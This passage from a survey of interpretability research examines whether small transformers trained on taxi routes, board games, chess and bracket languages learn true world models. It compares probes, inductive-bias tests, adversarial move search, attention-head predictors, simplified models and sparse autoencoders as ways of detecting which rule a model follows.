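A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract the state from a network's activations, at least on inputs like those it was trained and tested on, but not that the network uses this information to choose its next token. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) gives an example from the shortest-path taxi model, comparing two ways of finding a direction in activation space for each intersection. Directions from a trained probe identified the current intersection in 92% of cases, against 54% for directions from averaging activations. But when the directions were used to edit the activations and move the taxi's apparent position, the probe's directions produced the right next turn in only 21% of cases and the averaged ones in 36%.

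For the random-walk model, such edits gave strong evidence of an internal map. Averaged directions identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new rides. When a taxi was one move from its goal, the researchers subtracted the direction for its true position and added the direction for another intersection next to the goal. The model chose the turn that would reach the goal from the new position in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they used random intersection directions.

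This changes how to interpret the compression score. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, 94 of which failed the compression test. In all 146, the model's activations identified the correct shared intersection after both routes. The errors came later, during the continuations. The directions for more than 4,500 intersections overlap in a small part of the activation space. When the signal for the true intersection weakens, the signal for a wrong one can exceed it, and the model may then output a turn that is legal only at the wrong intersection.

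These slips mostly occur late in a ride when the goal is still far away. Such states make up 0.1% of states in rides like the training data and 5.4% in the researchers' test rides, but 57% of the moves that leave the map happen in them. When the researchers kept the two initial routes fixed and moved the goal farther away, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17, even though the activations still identified the shared intersection 99.8% of the time.

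A low compression score therefore does not show that a model fails to recognize two routes to the same place. The metric still detects misbehaviour on unfamiliar inputs, since the model does make moves that the map doesn't allow, but it points to the wrong cause. The failure resembles the sporadic errors on flip-flop strings more than a near-miss rule like counting. The new explanation is incomplete, because compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.69 when Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move. The two shortest-path models look poor by either method, as the researchers could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections from the models' activations.

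A high compression score can mislead as well. Early in training, another random-walk model scored 0.40 although only 1.8% of its rides stayed on the map. It accepted the same wrong continuations after both routes.

Changes to training may help a transformer keep track of the state. Because a transformer can look up any earlier token, next-token prediction does not force it to condense the past into a state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a second objective that trains the model so that its current internal state and the next token together predict its next internal state. In the comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, this raised compression only from 0.52 to 0.56 and detour success from 77.5% to 78.5%. The score of a probe that identifies which intersection each street leads to rose more, from 82% to 95%. *Toward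 Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training models to predict several tokens ahead improved compression and detour scores on the shortest-path data, though with detours at only 1% of steps.

### Inductive-bias probes

The tests so far examine a finished model on the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead examine how a model learns a new task. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and then adapt it to many tasks. If the model has learned the true state, it should generalize from a few examples in a way that depends only on that state.

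For an automaton, the procedure has three steps. The researchers give every state a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences, and then record its predictions on new sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels and compute two scores:

- R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)
- D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states).

They rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model that gives every input the same label does well on the first and badly on the second, as with compression and distinction.

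One test language describes moves along a line of five positions. A transformer that always predicted a legal move scored 0.48 and 0.68, and an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, a transformer whose top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 and 0.62. It was more likely to give two different boards the same label if they allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, the result was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. Grouping boards by their legal moves is a near-miss rule because it is enough to predict a legal next move but loses information needed to predict later ones.

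On Othello, a transformer with no pretraining did as well as the pretrained one on R-IB (0.71) and better on D-IB (0.84). Yet the pretrained one was far better at learning which player had more tiles on the board, with 96% accuracy against 75%. Pretraining had evidently taught it something useful about the board that the two scores did not reflect. Among the pretrained models, however, Vafa and colleagues found that better inductive-bias scores went with better performance on new board tasks.

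Their best-known experiment concerns planetary orbits. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. A simple comparison method with access to the true state recovered Newton's law every time. In a small separate test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models in mid-2025, also mostly failed to infer the forces from ten examples per solar system. However, the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces.

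Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit result largely to the experimental design. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing in the encoding initially to indicate that neighbouring tokens meant neighbouring positions. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep errors from accumulating. When the model's context was limited to the last two positions, a linear probe could read the force from its activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). With 100 positions, the force was less readable (about 0.9), but the parameters of the orbit's ellipse were almost perfectly readable.

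The long-context model had apparently learned Kepler's description of orbits instead of Newton's, and it predicted positions more accurately than the short-context model. Both descriptions are correct for a single planet around a fixed sun, so the training data do not determine which one a model should learn. A weakness of the reply is that it relies on linear probes, which show that the force can be read from the model but not that the model computes with it. The researchers also had to know which quantities to look for.

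Inductive-bias probes have the same limitation. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator must specify a world model to test. The probes can compare candidates, such as "the board" and "the set of legal moves", but they do not generate any.

### Searching for illegal moves in chess

In the more recent *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) call a model sound if its chosen next move is legal after every legal sequence. To refute soundness, they have an adversary play legal chess moves against the model until the model replies with an illegal one. The strongest adversary looks one move ahead and picks the legal move that maximizes the model's probability for some illegal reply. The test requires no threshold or finite automaton, and this adversary needs only the model's probabilities and a program that lists the legal moves.

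None of the 24 models was sound, although the best chose legal moves up to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. The adversary's success depended heavily on its method. Playing the model's least likely legal move, as in the taxi experiment, worked about as well as playing at random. Familiar openings made one model trained on 16 million human games look much sounder than it was. The strongest adversary succeeded against it in just under 40% of games that began with those openings, but in 86% of games that began with 60 random moves.

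Balogh and Jelasity also found little connection between the board that a probe reads from the last layer and the moves that the model makes. An adversary that tried to confuse the probe was weak, and when it did provoke an illegal move, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too. This seems to conflict with the successful edits to the taxi model. The reason may be that those edits were at layer 11 of 48, where the network could still act on a changed position, whereas by the last layer it may already have computed its move.

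## Counting or nesting: predicting the learned rule from attention patterns

The methods described so far either require the true rule or run the network on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tried the harder task of predicting which rule each of their 270 bracket-classifying transformers would follow on unfamiliar strings, using only its attention on familiar ones.

### Two rules and 270 models

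With o(j) and c(j) again counting the opening and closing brackets up to position j, the two candidate rules for a string of length n are:

- Equal-Count: accept if o(n) = c(n).
- Nested: accept if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The positive examples were random nested strings. For the negative examples, the researchers drew each bracket at random and discarded any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. All strings had an even length between 2 and 40. Each model trained on 200,000 different strings, five times each, and the researchers held back 1,000 more strings of the same kind for validation.

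A separate test set contained 1,000 strings with equal counts but wrong nesting, such as `())(`. Li and colleagues adopt the convention that rejecting these strings is correct, so a model that follows Nested perfectly scores 100% on this set and one that follows Equal-Count scores 0%.

The models had one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. The researchers also used three strengths of weight decay, a training penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero. For each of these 18 combinations they trained 15 models, using five random sets of initial weights and three random orders of the training data. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on the validation strings. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) first described this setting in *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* and released the weights of all 270 models.

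### What the models learned

The researchers grouped the models by their answers on the separating strings and found three clusters. One followed Equal-Count and another roughly followed Nested. Models in the third accepted a string if it began with `(` and rejected it if it began with `)`, a rule the researchers call First-Symbol.

| Layers | Models | Score of exactly 0% (Equal-Count) | Score of at least 90% (close to Nested) | First-Symbol |
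|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | 0 |

None of the one-layer models learned nesting. Most two-layer models tended towards nesting, and the three-layer models varied greatly. The number of heads per layer made no significant difference.

The scores are less clear-cut than Li and colleagues suggest when they cite the clusters as support for the view that a network either follows a rule or does not. Only three of the 270 models rejected all 1,000 separating strings. Only 53% counted as settled on one of the two main rules, which required a score that stayed at or below 20%, or at or above 80%, late in training. Many of the others presumably apply some mixture that neither formula describes, so the "learned rule" that a detector has to predict is approximate.

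Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards counting but two-layer models towards nesting. If weight decay favours simple solutions, as is often said, then which rule is simpler seems to depend on the architecture. In the most extreme cases, changing only the initial weights or the order of the data moved the score by more than 90 percentage points. LSTMs were more consistent, and all scored above 60%, so none had learned Equal-Count.

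Models that learned nesting often settled on it long after reaching near-perfect validation accuracy, so a perfect validation score does not mean the rule has stopped changing. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) retrained such models on altered data and showed that the training data can also change which rule they learn.

### The dormant heuristic

First-Symbol is the dormant heuristic described earlier, which these models apply only to unfamiliar strings. It would be right about 75% of the time on familiar strings, and it is right about 55% of the time on the separating strings. Of the 167,960 separating strings of length 20, for example, 92,378 begin with `)`.

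Li and colleagues suggest that these models contain a vestigial circuit, a part of the network that was useful early in training and never disappeared. On this account, a model first learns the crude shortcut and later learns to count. Counting then overrides the shortcut on familiar strings, but the shortcut still decides the answer on unfamiliar ones. *Interpretability Creationism*, an earlier essay in The Gradient, had raised the possibility of vestigial features because networks behave so differently early and late in training.

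Two pieces of evidence support this account. First, all 18 First-Symbol models had one layer and were trained without weight decay, while every one-layer model trained with weight decay ended up with Equal-Count. Weight decay tends to remove circuits that do not improve training performance. Second, many one-layer models that ended up with Equal-Count scored about 55% on the separating strings for a period during training. The researchers saved each model at five points, and the saved one-layer models that scored between 54% and 56% almost always judged strings by their first symbol.

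However, a single rule that accepts a string if the counts are equal and the first symbol is `(` explains the same behaviour without a dormant rule. It classifies every training string correctly and gives the same answers as First-Symbol on the separating strings, where the counts are always equal. Training could not correct it, because no training string has equal counts and begins with `)`. A model could follow this rule by checking the first symbol of every string but rejecting the string whenever the counts differ, whatever that symbol is. Weight decay would still remove the first-symbol check, since the check adds nothing to training accuracy.

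The two accounts predict the same answers, so only examining the network's internals could distinguish them. Li and colleagues did not locate the circuit.

### Heads that track violations

To predict which rule a model had learned, Li and colleagues examined each head's attention to the brackets from the end-of-string marker, where the model gives its answer. The depth at position j is d(j) = o(j) − c(j), and a position is a violation if its depth is negative. An equal-count string is nested exactly when it has no violations.

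A head tracks violations on a string if some attention threshold perfectly separates the violations from the other positions, whichever group gets more attention. This requirement is strict enough that a head with random attention weights would meet it about once in 19,000 tries on a string of length 20 with six violations. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions. In the familiar data, these strings are all negative examples, since a nested string has no violations.

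Almost all hierarchical heads belong to one of two types. A violation-detecting head pays more attention to violations. A sign-matching head favours violations if the string ends at a negative depth, and the other positions if it does not. Two strings that differ only in their last bracket show the difference:

| String | Depth at each position | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
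|---|---|---|---|
| `())())` | 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2 | positions 3, 5 and 6 | positions 3, 5 and 6 |
| `())()(` | 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0 | positions 3 and 5 | positions 1, 2, 4 and 6 |

The first string could appear in training, because it has two opening and four closing brackets. It ends at depth −2, so both types of head give more weight to the same positions. The second is a separating string, so it ends at depth zero, and a sign-matching head gives more weight to the positions that are not violations. A violation-detecting head might give positions 3 and 5 a weight of 0.16 each and the other four 0.08 each. The remaining attention would go to the markers at either end of the string.

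On familiar strings, 81% of the models with hierarchical heads had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both. No model had a hierarchical head in its first layer. This may be because a head can only sort positions by depth if an earlier layer has computed the depths, which would also help explain why no one-layer model learned nesting.

### How well the heads predict the rule

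Li and colleagues turned this observation into a test, which predicts that a model will follow Nested if it has at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings. They applied it to the 180 models with two or three layers and counted a model as Nested if it rejected more than half of the separating strings. Of the models the test picked out, 96% were Nested (precision), and it found 68% of all the Nested models (recall).

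From these figures and the reported frequencies of the head types, one can reconstruct the approximate numbers of models:

| | Follows Nested | Does not follow Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 87 | 4 |
| Has no hierarchical head | 41 | 48 |

Having a head is strong evidence that a model learned nesting. About 71% of these models are Nested, and the share rises to 96% among those with a head. Lacking a head is much weaker evidence against it. If a missing head were used as a warning sign of misgeneralization, it would catch about 48 of the 52 models that had not learned nesting, but 41 of its 89 warnings would be false. Overall, the test classifies about 75% of the models correctly, only slightly better than calling every model Nested.

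Depth and weight decay also influence which rule a model learns, so the heads might merely reflect those choices. A first check is to compare models with the same depth and weight decay, which Li and colleagues did for every multi-layer setting where scores fell on both sides of 50%. In each setting, the median score of the models without hierarchical heads was no higher than the bottom quartile of the models with them. In some settings, the two groups barely overlapped.

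The second check uses predictions for models that played no part in fitting the predictor. The researchers compared three sources of information:

- The presence of a hierarchical head.
- Five general attention statistics, such as the largest weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. They summarized each across the model's heads and trained a standard classifier on the results. None of these statistics refers to bracket depth.
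- The model's depth, number of heads per layer and weight decay, with no information about its internal activations.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen Nested model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5. In one version of the test, they fitted the predictors on 150 randomly chosen models and tested them on the other 120. In the other, they held out all 30 models that shared a particular depth and weight decay.

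| Predictor | Random split | Unseen depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

On the random split, the training settings alone beat both methods that use the model's internals. That split includes the one-layer models, which have no hierarchical heads and never learn nesting, so any of the predictors can classify them easily. The second column better shows what the attention patterns add. There, the training settings do little better than chance, while the attention patterns are still informative, although 0.73 is far from reliable.

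The general statistics do as well as the hierarchical heads without using the concept of depth, so a detector might not need a person to work out what distinguishes the candidate rules. But it does need models whose learned rules are already known, because the classifier has to learn which attention statistics go with which rule.

### What happens without the attention patterns

Li and colleagues used ablation to test whether the attention patterns that predict a model's rule also help the model apply it. They forced every head to spread its attention equally over all earlier positions, which removes any preference for violations. They ablated all the heads because some models have several hierarchical heads and others have none, and ablating different numbers of heads would make the comparison unfair.

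In models with violation-detecting heads, ablation lowered the score on the separating strings, as expected if those heads help to enforce nesting. In models with sign-matching heads, ablation raised the score, so the sign-matching pattern seemed to interfere with the nesting rule even though it was associated with that rule.

Ablating all the heads at once cannot show which of them caused the change, so the researchers also ablated heads one at a time. The effects were smaller but in the same directions. Replacing each head's attention with its average pattern over the test set, instead of a uniform pattern, gave the same result.

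The reversal is weaker evidence against causal explanations than it appears, because the ablation results group models by how their heads behave on the separating strings. The predictions use the heads' behaviour on familiar strings, which is often different. About a quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings become violation detectors on the separating ones. When Li and colleagues grouped the models by behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablation tended to lower the score for both groups. The heads that the prediction relies on may therefore mostly support nesting, with a minority that interfere.

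Sign-matching heads are more common on the separating strings in models trained with weight decay, so they do not look like leftovers from early training. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. They did not find the reversal in their second set of models, which turn English statements into questions. Ablating the predictive heads in those models changed almost nothing.

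Ablation lowered average accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6%. The effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. An experimenter who tested the heads only on familiar strings might have concluded that they hardly mattered. Li and colleagues propose that the models contain backup circuits that compensate for the lost attention patterns on familiar strings but are unreliable elsewhere.

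Counting is another possible explanation. A head with uniform attention averages over all the brackets, and this average can show whether half of them are opening brackets. Equal-Count needs only this information and is always right on familiar strings. An ablated model could therefore lose its ability to check nesting but stay accurate by counting. Uniform attention can in principle support nesting too, so the method does not rule out either rule in advance. Under either explanation, an ablation that has no effect on familiar data is weak evidence that the ablated mechanism is unimportant.

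### Prediction without a causal explanation

Interpretability researchers usually ask whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it identifies the actual causes of the network's behaviour, and they test this by changing the supposed causes. Li and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour on new inputs is a worthwhile goal in its own right, and that an unfaithful explanation can still do it. They call this position instrumentalist, after the view in the philosophy of science that a theory's purpose is to predict observations and that its concepts need not refer to real things.

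They compare their method to twin studies, in which geneticists learn about inheritance from correlations across many pairs of twins. Editing a single gene can be less informative because it may disrupt unrelated processes, and ablating part of a network has the same drawback. The aim of prediction also fits the proposal in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) that trustworthy explanations could serve as a richer kind of model evaluation than benchmark scores.

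The main evidence on the other side comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from 2024, would answer individual questions correctly after a change in the wording or format. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, has three steps:

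1. Find where the model stores an intermediate result that it uses, such as whether the price is above the lower bound.
2. Copy the activations at that place from the new question into the model's processing of questions it is known to answer correctly.
3. Predict a correct answer to the new question if the outputs change as the intermediate result implies they should.

On the familiar version of the price task, a probe trained to predict correctness from the last token of the question slightly outperformed the causal method, counterfactual simulation, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.91. When the researchers changed the currency format, the probe fell to 0.63 but counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.86. Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of ten such tests. Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour.

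The bracket results don't directly contradict this. Huang and colleagues predict whether one model will succeed on individual inputs, whereas Li and colleagues predict which of several rules a model has learned, based on many similar models. Across many models, an unused feature can help predict behaviour if the two share a cause. For example, learning to compute the depth at every position could produce both a sign-matching head and the ability to reject badly nested strings. The head would then predict the rule even if the model didn't use the head. But a different architecture or training method could stop the shared cause from producing both, which would make the prediction unreliable.

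Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a more general version of this objection in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They distinguish claims about association (two things occur together), intervention (what happens on average when one of them changes) and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case). Evidence for one kind of claim does not establish the next. They accept that a correlational method can work in practice, but argue that success on a test case supports wider conclusions only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the same test and fail later.

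The hierarchical heads do not meet this standard. A model could compute the depth at every position merely as a step towards the final count, and so have a hierarchical head but still accept `)(`. Roughly four models had a hierarchical head but did not follow Nested, so the head does not guarantee the rule. Li and colleagues could reply that they claim only an association, and that it held up on models they had set aside. The disagreement is then mainly about how far to trust the association beyond the tested population.

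A more practical objection is that the test requires knowing the candidate rules. Li and colleagues defined hierarchical heads in terms of depth, the quantity that separates Nested from Equal-Count, and anyone who knows this can run the model on `)(` instead. The general attention statistics partly avoid this problem, but to fit them the researchers needed the learned rules of 150 other models, which they had determined by running those models on separating strings.

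This kind of calibration takes little compute for bracket classifiers. The largest of these transformers has about 153,000 parameters, and training the whole collection, including the LSTMs used for comparison, took about 25 hours on a modern GPU. Nobody can train hundreds of copies of a leading language model to find out which internal patterns go with which behaviour. Li and colleagues also expect individual attention heads to have less isolated roles in larger models, which would make patterns like these harder to find.

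*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a large language model's internal activations help predict its behaviour, without using such a population. AI agents were given a transcript of a model's behaviour and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated whether one caused the other.

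The comparison with the bracket models is imperfect. A transcript already contains many clues about why a model behaved as it did, but all 270 bracket models give nearly the same answers on familiar strings, so those answers contain almost none. Internal evidence could therefore add more in the bracket experiment than in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues.

How well a hierarchical head predicts nesting in a new model depends on how closely that model resembles the original population. If the model is another small transformer with two or three layers, trained on the same strings, a hierarchical head makes it very likely that the model learned the nesting rule. If its depth and weight decay are new, the AUROC of 0.73 applies, though that figure comes from models with the same basic architecture, task and training data. The experiment gives no error rate for models trained in other ways.

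## Bracket models whose simplified explanations fail on new inputs

Hierarchical heads predicted the learned rule across a large collection of models. Interpretability researchers more often study a single model, and they usually simplify it first, for example by looking at one head's attention pattern or reducing the model's internal vectors to a few dimensions they can plot. Two studies of bracket models show how the resulting explanations can mislead.

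### Myopic methods

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls an interpretability method myopic if it examines individual components of a network, such as one head's attention pattern or one weight matrix, without considering the network as a whole. The paper studies transformers that predict the next symbol in strings of correctly nested brackets, with several bracket types and a limited nesting depth.

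To predict a closing bracket, such a model must identify the last unmatched opening bracket. The obvious way is to attend to that bracket. Researchers call this attention pattern stack-like, because a conventional program would keep the unmatched brackets on a stack, a list from which it removes the latest entry first. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang observed the pattern in trained transformers in 2020, and Yao and colleagues designed a transformer that works this way in 2021.

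Wen and colleagues prove that a transformer does not need stack-like attention. Their theorem concerns two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. The second layer adds up a vector for each bracket read so far, weighted by the attention that bracket receives, and rescales the total to a fixed length, so only its direction matters. The proof resembles the pumping lemma, a standard tool in formal language theory that works by repeating part of a string.

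1. With three bracket types, `([]` and `{[]` differ only in their first bracket. The next closing bracket must be `)` in the first case and `}` in the second.
2. Insert n more copies of `[]` after the first bracket of each string. The correct closing brackets stay the same. If each inserted pair contributes a vector s, the total changes by n × s.
3. Suppose s is not zero. As n increases, the inserted pairs swamp the contribution of the first bracket, and both totals end up pointing in the direction of s. The predictions for the two strings converge, so the network cannot be right about both at every length.
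4. A network that is right at every length therefore needs s = 0, which means that the contributions of a matching pair must cancel.

For this to happen, the ratio between the model's attention to an opening bracket and its attention to the matching closing bracket must be the same whichever closing bracket the model has just read. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. It is also sufficient in the sense that an attention pattern that meets it can belong to a network that predicts perfectly, if the first layer represents the brackets distinctly enough and the final part of the network is large enough.

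Uniform attention meets the condition with a ratio of one. Suppose every opening bracket adds a vector specific to its type and depth, and the matching closing bracket subtracts the same vector. After `([]`, the vectors for `[` and `]` cancel and leave only the one for `(`. The rest of the network can compute the answer from the total, even though attention is uniform.

Uniform attention is also enough for counting, as noted for the ablated bracket models. The difference between counting and nesting is then in the vectors the brackets contribute, which an attention plot does not show.

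A second theorem covers models that are nearly optimal on strings of a fixed length N. It allows a matching pair to have some effect, but the limit on that effect, relative to the rest of the total, shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The theorem requires a loss that is exponentially small in N, so it describes almost perfect models, not typical trained ones.

A third theorem concerns sufficiently large transformers with random weights. With high probability, setting some weights to zero can make such a network imitate either of two quite different smaller transformers, and any one chosen weight matrix can end up identical in both versions. This is possible because the matrix may sit in a layer that only passes information along. Inspecting that matrix alone would therefore not distinguish the two networks. The theorem shows that such networks exist, but not that ordinary training produces them.

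### Attention patterns after training

Wen and colleagues tested whether training favours stack-like attention. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings with two bracket types, a maximum depth of four and fewer than 28 symbols. All the models predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on strings like the training data, but their attention was typically not stack-like.

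The attention patterns also differed between models that started from different random weights. The researchers summed the squared differences between the entries of two patterns and averaged the result over 40 sets of starting weights. On one test string, the average was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. When the researchers fixed the first layer to supply only type and depth, the average fell to 0.24, so attention patterns vary much less when the rest of the network has less freedom.

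Balance was more informative than the pattern's appearance. Among models with a fixed first layer, those with larger violations of the balance condition tended to be less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 symbols. Wen and colleagues then added a regularizer, a training penalty that encourages balance. They put a block of nested brackets, such as `([])`, in front of a training string and penalized any change in the model's predictions for that string. The block should make no difference, because all its brackets are matched. Models trained with this penalty violated the condition less and did better on long strings.

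The size of the violation is almost a usable detector. An evaluator can calculate it from the network's internal vectors without running the network on any long strings. It also combines the first layer's output, the attention scores and the vectors that each bracket contributes, so it isn't myopic. But the calculation assumes that matching brackets should cancel, which an evaluator knows only from the intended rule.

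An attention pattern can also look meaningful but have nothing to do with the model's task. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to copy bracket strings, which it did with more than 96% accuracy. In one layer, positions attended to closing brackets, and in another they avoided one type of bracket. Neither pattern has anything to do with copying. The network can copy a symbol through its residual connections, which carry information past the attention heads.

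Wen and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't rule out understanding a particular model by working out how its parts combine. The results also don't show that stack-like attention never appears.

### Replacing a model with a simpler one

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on 20 bracket types with a maximum nesting depth of ten, and found stack-like attention. Plots of the model's internal vectors suggested a simple algorithm in which the first layer computes the depth at each position and the second uses the depth to find the most recent unmatched bracket. The researchers then built simplified versions of the model that keep only the kind of information such plots show, and compared their predictions with the original's.

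They simplified the second layer's attention, which depends on two vectors for each position, a query and a key. A position attends most to the positions whose keys best match its query. The three simplifications were:

- **Projection.** Keep only the parts of the queries and keys that lie along a few singular vectors, the directions that account for most of their variation.
- **Clustering.** Sort the queries and keys into groups and replace each one with the centre of the nearest group, much as automaton extraction divides a network's states into cells.
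- **One-hot attention.** Give all the attention to the best-matching position and none to the others.

The researchers fitted the first two to the queries and keys from 1,000 training strings. One-hot attention needs no data.

The model trained on 200,000 strings, and each test set had 20,000. The test sets differed in depth and in structure, which is the order of opening and closing brackets regardless of type. For example, `([])` and `[()]` have the same structure. The accuracy figures are for closing brackets at least ten positions after the opening brackets they match.

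| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | Projection to four dimensions | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures with new bracket types | Perfect | Almost always agrees with the original | Close to the original |
| New structures, same maximum depth | Almost perfect | Differs considerably | Close to the original |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Differs considerably | Slightly more accurate than the original |

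Reducing the original 32-dimensional queries and keys to four dimensions seems to summarize them very well on familiar structures, but on new structures the simplified model makes mistakes that the original does not. Clustering causes similar problems.

One of the most prominent features of the queries and keys is whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. The simplified models preserve this distinction but blur finer ones, so they often mistakenly attend to a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model fails on some strings at depths 11 and 12 that the original model gets right.

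One-hot attention, by contrast, lets the simplified model avoid some of the original model's mistakes. On deeply nested strings, the original sometimes gives the correct bracket more attention than any other but still answers wrongly, because too much of its attention goes elsewhere. One-hot attention puts all the attention on the correct bracket in these cases, which removes the interference.

An evaluator who studied the four-dimensional version instead of the original model could therefore wrongly conclude that the original does poorly on new structures, which it handles almost perfectly. One who studied the one-hot version could underestimate the original's failures on deep nesting, because the one-hot version handles deep nesting better.

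However, the result for new structures depends less on a change in distribution than it seems to. Thirty brackets can be nested in more than nine million ways without exceeding depth ten, so a fresh string from the training distribution almost always has a new structure. The test set of familiar structures contains only strings of at most 30 symbols. When Friedman and colleagues tested a fresh sample from the training distribution, the results were nearly identical to those for long strings with new structures. An ordinary held-out sample would therefore have revealed the false alarm. The one-hot version's error appeared only on strings deeper than any in such a sample.

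### Code completion

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment on code. They trained four-layer transformers with four heads per layer to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions, with brackets nested at most three deep. They simplified one head at a time by projection and tested the models on new Java functions and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. When the original model was right, the simplified one agreed with it more often on Java than on the other three languages.

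The gap was larger when the model had to predict closing brackets or words that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller when it had to predict spaces or Java keywords such as `return`. The first two predictions are more algorithmic because the model must find one particular earlier symbol and use it exactly. For a space or a keyword, several nearby characters usually point to the same answer, so a slightly wrong attention pattern does little harm.

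One attention head stood out because reducing its queries and keys from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in an unfamiliar language. This head appears to be part of an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and predicts the same continuation. The removed dimensions seem to matter more for this copying when the language is unfamiliar.

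Deeper nesting in Java produced no visible gap between the model and its simplified versions. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the surrounding code often indicates the right bracket, unlike in their artificial strings. There was also no gap in one test on SCAN, an artificial dataset in which a model translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of actions. The transformer and its simplified versions all did well on a verb in combinations not seen in training. On longer sequences there was a small gap. Simplified models therefore don't always fail on new inputs, and the size of the change in the data is a poor predictor of whether they will.

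### Sparse autoencoders on formal languages

Many researchers now simplify models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognizable property of the input. With a formal language, they know which properties matter and can check whether the features match them.

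In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on three languages: Dyck-2, Expr (arithmetic expressions), and a simple fragment of English. Over 99% of the strings each transformer generated were valid. In the sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the researchers found features that looked right. For Dyck-2, one feature was active on brackets above a certain depth, and others linked opening brackets to their partners. For Expr, where operators come before their operands, one feature was active exactly when the string needed one more expression to be complete. For English, each part of speech had a feature.

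The researchers then tested whether the features affected the output. They fixed the Expr feature at its maximum, at zero or at minus its maximum, and let the model complete unfinished strings. If the model used this feature to decide when to stop, a high or low setting should have made it stop too early or too late. In the reported examples, the strings needed one, two, four or eight more expressions, and the model supplied the right number at every setting. Fixing the adjective feature in English had essentially no effect either.

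Finding a feature that matches the intended rule does not show that the model uses it, just as a successful probe does not. If changing the feature makes no difference, the model may still use it, because other features could carry the same information. A detector that relies on finding such features could therefore lead an evaluator to trust a model that follows a different rule.

The results also depended heavily on how the data was normalized and how the autoencoders enforced sparsity. Menon and colleagues replaced the transformers' activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions and measured the share of generated strings that were still valid. For autoencoders that keep only the k strongest features, the average share ranged from 0.06% to 50% on Dyck-2 and from 0% to 99.9% on Expr, depending on the normalization. Autoencoders that used the more common sparsity penalty did much worse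 in most settings.

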